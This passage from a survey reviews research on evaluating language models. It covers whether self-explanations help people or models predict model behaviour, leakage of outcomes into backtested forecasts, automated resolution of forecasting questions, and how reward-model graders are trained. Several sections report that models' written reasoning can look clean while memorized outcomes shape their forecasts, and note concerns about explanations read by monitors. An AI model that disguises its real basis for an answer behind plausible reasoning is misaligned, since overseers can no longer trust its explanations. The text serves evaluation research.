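In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human observers on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. In the preference task, the tested model picks the more helpful of two replies to a post. Three people, who had passed a qualification exam, judged each related question. These are the average values of Cohen's kappa:

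| Task | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Preference judgements | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 can approximate human simulators. They kept people for StrategyQA and used GPT-4 for the preference task. People agreed least on the preference task, which makes it the hardest place to tell what GPT-4 should reproduce.

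A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that every question has one right prediction, that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that observers make mistakes independently. If two observers find the right prediction with probabilities $a$ and $b$, their kappa is

$$\kappa = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

On the preference task, a kappa of 0.265 between people means that each person is right about 76% of the time. GPT-4's kappa of 0.296 with those people means that it is right about 79% of the time. This supports the researchers' suggestion that GPT-4 was less noisy than a person, though the difference is small. But a majority vote of three such people would be right about 85% of the time. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 could replace one annotator but not the panel of three.

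The assumptions may also be too favorable. Chen and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task. In one case, a model compared average lifespans to decide whether a monkey would outlive a human. Some annotators thought this explanation was enough to predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks. Others disagreed because it gave no lifespans for either animal. If people reasonably draw different conclusions from an explanation, there is no single human prediction for GPT-4 to reproduce. GPT-4 can then "replace" people only in the sense that it disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other.

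The choice of simulator also makes the tasks harder to compare. Average precision was 89.0% on preference judgements and 79.8% on StrategyQA, even though the models were less accurate on preferences. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models decide preferences in a simpler way. But GPT-4 made the predictions on one task and people on the other, and half of GPT-4's predictions were about itself, so the gap may partly reflect who was predicting.

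### Subtracting what the observer already knew

A precision of 80% sounds good until one asks how often the observer would have been right without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measure this directly. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the second answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They define normalized simulatability gain (NSG) as

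$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the explanation has removed 0.06 of the 0.20 error rate, and the NSG is 0.30. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means that the explanation made predictions less accurate. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. For example, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives an NSG of 0.50.

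To limit the dollar-bill problem, Mayne and colleagues kept the related questions close to the originals. They used seven datasets. Six are tables in which each row describes a person, and the seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. A question from one of the tables might describe a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, and ask whether he has heart disease. The related question came from another row in the same table that differed in at most two features, such as age. The datasets gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Eighteen language models answered questions and explained their answers. Five other language models, or members of the same group, made the predictions.

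Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve into the men when the sexes were swapped.

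It is less clear that the gain comes from learning how the model reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. They emphasise the difference, which was positive in all five families, as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. That may be right, but a predictor evidently gets most of the benefit from any competent argument for the same answer. (In a different test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.)

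Some of the gain also came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. People may not have this tendency. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people who hadn't yet seen an explanation often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer.

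### Where explanations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues reached a much less favourable result in August 2026. They looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to ordinary user prompts, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, was given a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but only once in 30 after the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

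For each experiment, a simulator predicted, yes or no, whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counted as a change if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved the rate by at most 15. The simulator read the conversation, either alone or with the model's explanation of its behaviour. The five simulators ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

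Explanations from the original models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not improve the simulators' predictions. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. They named specific edits with great confidence and were often wrong, which misled strong simulators that could have predicted well from the conversation alone.

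Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. This seems plausible. If a model explains that age and chest pain drove its diagnosis, that explanation also helps predict its diagnosis for the next patient in the table. To explain the `randomNum` mistake, the model would have to identify two parameter names in a 50-line script as the cause, and nothing in the script points to them.

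The effect of the simulator is harder to dismiss. The same trained explanations would pass a test with a weak simulator but fail one with a strong simulator, and a researcher who used only one simulator would have no way of noticing this.

### People and models on the same kind of question

Neither of those studies included human observers. Hong and Roth, in January 2026, used both human and model observers. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

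Two language models did a similar task and appeared to gain far more from explanations than people did. Across all conditions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while people always had to choose "yes" or "no". The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers to variations written by GPT-3.5. The models' figures are for step-by-step explanations, while the figures for people combine step-by-step explanations with ones written after the answer.

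| Observer | Accuracy, without → with explanation | Share of questions guessed | Accuracy when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.0% → 54.0% | 100% → 100% | 56.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.8% → 65.9% | 44.2% → 77.2% | 80.8% → 85.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% → 69.3% | 59.1% → 79.9% | 82.6% → 86.8% |

Much of the models' gain came from guessing more often instead of declining. If they had flipped a coin whenever they declined, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have gone from about 64% to 77%, and GPT-4.1 from 69% to 79%. Those gains of roughly 14 and 10 points are still far from the small loss among people.

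The models were also poor at predicting what people would predict. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as a person about 60% of the time, and the newer, stronger GPT-4.1 did so about 57% of the time. Coin flips would match 50% of the time.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models. The evidence for people is thin, because a gain of two correct predictions per hundred could easily be chance and the volunteers had already seen the questions once. The rise in their confidence is much larger and more worrying. One volunteer read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and took it as a sign that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone away from a correct guess. A test that records only a simulator's accuracy can't detect when people become surer without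 becoming more accurate.

### Predicting longer answers

Predictions of free-text answers are harder to score than predictions of yes-or-no answers, which are either right or wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a language model predict short written answers and scores the predictions with exact match and F1, the word-overlap measures from early reading tests. Explanations that a language model had rewritten to be more fluent didn't necessarily lead to better predictions, which fits the finding that plausibility and precision are nearly unrelated.

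Because nobody could predict a whole news summary word for word, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, break an explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes". A new article counts as predictable if it contains everything the units mention. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's summary of that article. If the summary covers four of five units, precision is 0.8.

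They tried this on news summaries and on medical advice, with GPT-4 Turbo as the tested model and students as annotators:

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, explanation before the answer | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after the answer | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Kappa between people | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Kappa between GPT-4 Turbo and people | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits tasks based on a skill, such as summarizing, better than those based on knowledge. A small change in a patient's symptoms can rightly change the advice, so an explanation for one patient may be little help in predicting the advice for the next.

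However, the high precision for summaries may not mean much. Nearly any decent summary includes the key event, so an observer could have predicted that without the explanation. The study has no condition without explanations, so it can't separate the explanation's effect from what people already know about summaries.

The kappas are higher than those from 2023, but the task was easier. The annotators, human or model, only had to check whether each unit appeared in a text, which is closer to matching an answer with a reference than to predicting what a model will do. High agreement on this step also doesn't correct errors from the earlier steps, where GPT-4 Turbo was much less reliable. It broke down 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and the explanation made the answer predictable for just 52 of its 90 new medical questions.

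### When the simulator is stronger than a person

Chen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches how the model really reaches its answers, and simulatable if a person can use it to predict those answers. A model's raw weights would be perfectly faithful, but a person couldn't predict anything from them. As the simulator standing in for the person gets stronger, a test of simulatability becomes more like a test of faithfulness, because a strong simulator may use details that a person would miss.

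A strong simulator can also make an explanation look less useful than it would be to a person, simply because it needs less help. The predictors that Mayne and colleagues used show this pattern (the last column follows from the two accuracies):

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
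| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Normalizing was meant to account for high baselines, but the two strongest predictors still gained less than the others. The five predictors largely agreed on which models explain themselves best, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of models is therefore probably more reliable than the size of any gain.

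Hong and Roth found that people gained less than either of their models. If the pattern extended to people, they would gain the most, because they predict less well than a strong model. People don't seem to fit anywhere on the scale from weak to strong simulators, so choosing a weaker model doesn't make the test more like one with people.

A strong simulator is the right choice when another model, such as an automated monitor, will read the explanations, because it resembles that reader. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, for example, labels its simulator prompt as one for a "reasoning monitor". But if the claim is that explanations help people understand a model, some people have to predict the model's answers, both with and without the explanations. The simulator's predictions have to agree with theirs, and its gains from the explanations have to be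 similar too.

Such a check can be fairly small if it only has to test for a large gain. If guesses were independent, reliably detecting a gain of two points would take around 9,000 guesses in each condition, while a gain of ten points would take fewer than 400. Hong and Roth collected about 700 per condition, which is too few to tell whether explanations helped people at all, but probably enough to rule out a gain as large as the models'.

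## Forecasting past events as if the outcome were unknown

Researchers can check a prediction of a model's next answer by running the model, but they can't score a forecast about next year's election until the election happens. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe waiting for the outcome as the ideal test but impractical for comparing new models quickly. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about past events and score its forecasts immediately.

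The model's training data may include the outcome. Recent models' training data cover most of the past, so few past questions remain whose outcomes the data don't reveal. Comparing several models is harder still, because every question must have resolved after the latest of their training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end.

Simulated ignorance is an attempt to get around this by prompting the model to forecast as if it knew of nothing that happened after a stated date. It resembles telling a grader to defer to a false reference answer, except that the model has to set aside years of news instead of one fact.

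### The Brier score

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared error that Feng and colleagues used for stated confidences:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a forecast of 0.5 scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it didn't happen, 0.5 still scores 0.25, but 0.9 scores 0.81.

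Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's score on average. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.25, where lower is better. But a model that has memorized the outcome can safely forecast 0.99 for an event that happened.

Even a vague memory of the outcome improves a forecast's score a lot. Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without that memory and the event happened, giving a squared error of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes a fraction $w(2-w)$ of the squared error.

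They also created such memories deliberately by training two copies of a model on news-style documents that were identical except that only one copy's stated the outcomes. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The gain was largest on the questions that were hardest for the other copy.

### Nine models told to forget everything since January 2023

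*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when all the questions were still open. If the instruction worked, the models should have scored about equally well on both groups.

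Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions than on the later ones. The instruction made the forecasts on the older questions worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap. For example, if a model scores 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the later ones, whose answers it can't know, the instruction would raise the first score to about 0.17 (lower is better), which is still much better than 0.24.

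The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones. Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars get so much coverage that models' knowledge of them is stronger and harder to suppress. This fits the earlier finding that graders have more trouble with false references about famous people than about obscure ones.

A prompt could narrow or even close the gap without removing the outcome from the model's memory. A model that has memorized that a ceasefire never came might output 20% instead of 2% because the prompt told it to act ignorant. Its Brier score would then be closer to that of a forecaster who didn't know the outcome, even though the forecast still came from memory.

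### Clean reasoning, leaked outcomes

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, then had GPT-4o check the reasoning for facts from after the stated date. Under the cutoff prompt, GPT-4o found none in about 98% to 99% of the reasoning. Human annotators checked a sample of 36 and agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time (a kappa of 0.86), so GPT-4o probably wasn't missing many obvious violations. The models still had an advantage on the older questions.

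A memory can influence a forecast without appearing in the text. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its explanation was that such ceasefires are rare, and it gave 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. The same text could have come from a forecaster who knew nothing about 2023 or from a model that had learned in training that the war continued and picked a base rate to suit that outcome.

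The three models with built-in reasoning had larger gaps than the other six, 0.086 against 0.064. With step-by-step prompting, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for correct answers, trains them to write acceptable reasons for an answer they have already memorized. The reasoning models may instead have memorized more, and with so few models the difference could also be due to which ones happened to be in each group.

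Another experiment seems to show the opposite. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes questions such as when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, given a stated knowledge cutoff of 2018. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. Two models without built-in reasoning switched to the expected answer on 13% to 20% of such questions, while two reasoning models did so on 48% to 72%.

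But a model can pass this test even if it knows what happened. If it knows why the Games were postponed, it can work out that the expected answer is 2020. That kind of reasoning doesn't work for forecasting, because the model has no way to look up what probability it would have given in 2018.

Better prompts help somewhat on these questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and then recall a relevant dated fact before answering. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, whereas asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%.

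### Whether the later questions were harder

Li and colleagues checked whether the models did worse on the later questions because those questions were harder. Forecasts that people made on Metaculus during the first two weeks of each question had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so people found the two groups about equally hard.

However, people made their forecasts when each question opened, while the prompt told the models to answer every question as if it were January 2023. The older questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the later ones at least two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the later questions, since the distant future is harder to predict. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from models following the instruction.

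The later group may also include questions whose answers a model had seen, which would make the gap too small. One of the researchers' examples of true ignorance is a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a listed cutoff of January 2025, and in its reasoning it cited a November 2024 report that a deal was close.

Comparing two models on the same questions controls for difficulty. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data end in September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek isn't a better forecaster in general, because on questions that neither model could have seen, it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21.

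DeepSeek may have remembered the outcomes, but it had also read roughly three more months of ordinary news. Knowing in November that talks are going well, for example, improves a forecast of a December deal without revealing the result. Using either kind of knowledge violates the instruction to forget everything since January 2023, so the comparison is still evidence that the prompt failed. But it involves only two models, and Li and colleagues don't report the number of questions or a margin of error.

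Knowing recent news can give a model a large advantage. Zhang and Stadie scored five models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized an answer. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for how well human forecasters did. That is close to the 0.064 gap Li and colleagues found for models without built-in reasoning. Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing scores from before and after a cutoff isn't enough to distinguish memorized outcomes from recent background knowledge without some outside reference.

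A sudden jump in the Brier score at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, because the benefit of recent news should fade gradually. Li and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose by about 0.13 and 0.17 at each model's cutoff. This is probably the study's strongest evidence of leakage, although it is based on coarse quarterly averages. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) on questions that resolved within 90 days of the cutoff. They found no significant leakage in several other models, but their tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

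Simulated ignorance clearly isn't a reliable substitute for real ignorance, but it is much less certain that the 52% figure accurately estimates how much the models remembered.

### Leaks from the question and the search engine

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a backtest reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a backtest in 2025 that includes a question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another were open to this kind of deduction. The remedy is to use only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the backtest, whether it was yes or no.

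Search engines can also reveal what happened after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Even if the pages were old, today's ranking algorithm probably reflects what became important later.

### Alternatives to prompting

The safest alternative is to ask about events that resolve after the model's training. *ForecastBench*, for example, uses questions about future events. For faster results, researchers can use events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data.

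The second approach depends on knowing when the training data end, and published cutoffs may be wrong. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, but it gave the correct date when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was that month. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

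Another approach is to train models only on text from before a certain date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Teaching such models to follow instructions is tricky because the training examples usually come from modern models or annotators, who might include facts from after the cutoff. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues had a modern model write examples using only content from a dated document and a fixed list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

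In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger models of this kind, with up to 4 billion parameters. Their largest model averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size, and 58.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. These results look less encouraging than the paper's conclusion that avoiding future text reduces performance very little.

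Date-limited models can't show how well a frontier model forecasts, but they are useful for measuring leakage. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. Models that couldn't have known the answer still ranked the quarters correctly up to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, apparently because they associated certain dates and eras with growth. Scoring better than chance therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the outcome. But six of seven ordinary models also beat a date-limited model on the same questions, which is much better evidence that they remember.

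Two other methods try to stop an ordinary model from using information from after the cutoff date. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rely only on earlier evidence. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the reasons for a forecast into separate claims, checks the date of each, and has the model rewrite the forecast if any claim dates from after the cutoff. Checking claims should prevent more violations than a prompt does, but a model that has memorized the outcome could still choose facts from before the cutoff that point towards it.

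### Reading the probability

Before anyone can score a forecast, a program has to find the probability in the response. Most prompts ask for a fixed format. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) asks for "Forecast: X%", and *ForecastBench* (2024) asks for a number between asterisks. The asterisks distinguish the final probability from the initial probability, odds and revised probability that some of its prompts have the model write first. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) lets the model write freely and uses a second model to extract the number.

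Extraction errors can greatly worsen a forecast's score. If a model writes that there is a 90% chance an event *won't* happen and the extractor returns 0.9 instead of 0.1, the Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.81 when the event doesn't happen. The extractor also has to distinguish 0.7 from 0.7%. If the model gives a range, such as 60% to 70%, the midpoint is a reasonable choice, but researchers should set that rule before they see the outcomes.

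Open-ended questions need both an answer and a probability that it is correct. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks for them in separate tags and gives a score of

$$S = \begin{cases} -(1-p)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1-p^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected score is highest when the model states $p = q$. That maximum is $q^2 - 1$, which rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly. A grader still has to decide whether the answer matches what happened.

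### Deciding whether the event happened

Someone also has to establish the outcome, which forecasters call resolving the question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) automated this for 1,499 questions about late 2025. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent searched the web for each answer, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreement.

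An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. The system made four errors, and the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Two were wrong yes-or-no answers. The other two were among three questions that the system should have cancelled because the required data weren't available, but it cancelled only one.

The hardest questions often required proof that something had *not* happened. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported. But the Gemini agents got a question wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because finding no news of this didn't mean that it hadn't happened.

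Even a few wrong resolutions can distort the scores, and they penalise confident forecasters most, even when their confidence is justified. Suppose a forecaster always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.09. If 2% of the outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, the score rises to about 0.103. The same errors barely change the score of a forecaster who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time.

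Automated resolution was much less accurate in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Three models read up to ten dated sources about each of 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose staff had already resolved them. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched the staff 83.4% of the time, while always answering "no" would have matched 59%. Accuracy was 93% on sports but only 58% on companies. The overall result is probably lower than that of Bosse and colleagues because the models were weaker, each question got only one search, and nobody had filtered out questions that were hard to resolve automatically.

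Voting improved on the best single model by only one percentage point, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time. Showing the models each other's arguments lowered accuracy to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

The votes were more useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. On the 47% of questions where the models agreed and were confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. That implies an accuracy of about 71% on the rest, so people would still have to resolve roughly half the questions.

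Some disputes have no clear factual answer. Polymarket, another prediction market, asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether the outfit counted as a suit.

Critics objected that he had no tie and that the pieces weren't a set. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who decided that the answer was no.

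Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 disputed Polymarket questions to five models with web search. The best model agreed with the token holders' vote 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%, but the vote itself may be wrong. The researchers relied on a prompt to stop the models from using information published after each vote, so a model could have found the result online and repeated it.

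## Training graders on preference data and labelled verdicts

Most of the graders described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. A developer can also train a model specifically to grade, much as xFinder, a small model, was trained to extract answers. A trained grader can be small enough to run cheaply millions of times, and training can correct mistakes that persist under every prompt. But the grader's verdicts then depend on how people or other models labelled its training data.

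### Preference pairs and correctness labels

Graders learn from two kinds of data. Preference pairs record only which of two responses a person or a model preferred. Correctness labels mark a single response as correct or incorrect.

Correctness labels are easy to produce when an answer key exists. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model solves problems with known answers, a rule marks each solution, and the model is then trained to predict those marks. Zhou and colleagues built the maths data for their Libra graders in a similar way, but removed the reference answer after labelling so that the graders learn to judge solutions without one. Verifiers such as xVerify and CompassVerifier keep the reference answer in the prompt and learn the easier task of comparing a solution's answer with it.

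Preference pairs are useful for training graders on tasks that have no answer key. For example, people can say which of two short stories they prefer, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story grader trained on such choices.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model has to learn a score from preference pairs even though the pairs contain no scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It turns the scores of two responses, $r_a$ and $r_b$, into a probability that $a$ wins:

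$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner $w$ over the loser $l$:

$$L = -\ln P(w \succ l)$$

Four pairs show how it behaves:

| Winner's score | Loser's score | Probability given to the winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
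| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model gives to the winner. It is 0.73 for the last pair, which the model ranks incorrectly, and 0.05 for the first.

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so no particular score means "correct". Anyone using a model trained this way as a verifier has to choose a cut-off.

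Zhou and colleagues tested five score models on Libra Bench, the set of hard maths responses they had also used to test general models. They gave each score model the cut-off that maximised its accuracy on that test. Even so, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got only 55.1% of the verdicts right, when guessing would give 50%. The same model scored 94.3% on Reward Bench, a popular test of choosing the better of two responses. Libra Bench's harder questions must account for some of the gap, but a high score on preference pairs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise a correct answer.

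### Scores and written verdicts

A score model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. A generative reward model instead produces its judgement as text, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict or a score. Generating this text takes more compute, but a person can read it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes generative models as better at handling data unlike their training data.

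Writing out an assessment doesn't by itself seem to help graders much in judging correctness. The best score model on Libra Bench, AceMath-72B-RM, got 66.6% of the verdicts right, close to the 69.1% of GPT-4.1, the best of the general models without built-in reasoning. Skywork-Critic, a model trained to write critiques, got 57.7%. Only the reasoning models did clearly better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 78.8%.

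Long reasoning is wasteful on easy cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a grader that draws five samples and reasons at length only when the samples disagree too much.

A written score is also coarse, because the model has to settle on one number. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid this without any training. If a grader puts 60% probability on a score of 15 and 40% on a score of 16, it would normally write 15, but they use the average, 15.4. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, ordinary scoring left 27% of comparisons tied. Using more of the possible scores in the average raised the share of right choices between a successful and a failed attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. They then put the averages into the Bradley-Terry formula to get probabilities. (Because they first rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, even the largest possible difference gives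 a probability of only 73%.)

### Turning preference pairs into written judgements

A score model can train on preference pairs directly. A grader that writes needs examples of written judgements, and a preference pair contains only the verdict. Zhou and colleagues filled the gap in these steps:

1. They put the question, both responses and the criteria into a prompt.
2. DeepSeek-R1 wrote judgements, each with its reasoning and a verdict.
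3. They kept the judgements whose verdict matched the recorded preference, a method called rejection sampling.
4. They trained the new grader to reproduce those judgements.
5. The grader then wrote judgements of its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the verdict matched the preference.

With only two possible verdicts, bad reasoning often passes the filter in step 3. Suppose the stronger model reasons correctly about 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, which adds another 20%, so a quarter of the judgements that survive will have reasoning that doesn't support the verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that several recent studies therefore supervise the reasoning as well. The RightDiff grader has to list the differences between the responses, derive criteria from them and apply each criterion before giving a verdict.

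*Judging the Justification* (2026) describes another remedy. For each training example, GPT-4o writes three judgements and Qwen3-8B writes five. Each judgement gets a score that combines its verdict with the quality of its reasoning:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1 + \lambda}, \quad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

$O$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $Q$ is the quality of the reasoning. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $Q$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a right verdict with poor reasoning ($Q = 0.2$) scores 0.73, and a wrong verdict with perfect reasoning scores 0.33. The best and worst judgements then form a new preference pair. If all eight verdicts are right, the two differ only in their reasoning. If all eight are wrong, the researchers discard the example.

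Discarding such examples removes the cases on which people and the stronger model disagree most, so the grader learns mainly from cases that the stronger model already judged as people did. *Rewarding Creativity* avoided this when training its story grader. Where the stronger model's verdicts were inconsistent or depended on the order of the stories, its reasoning was left out, but the human label was still used as the reward in reinforcement learning.

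### JudgeLM and the value of references

An early approach was distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's output. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, collected answers to 105,000 questions from 11 open models and had GPT-4 score pairs of answers and explain the scores, which cost about $4,000. They then trained models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's judgements, without any human labels.

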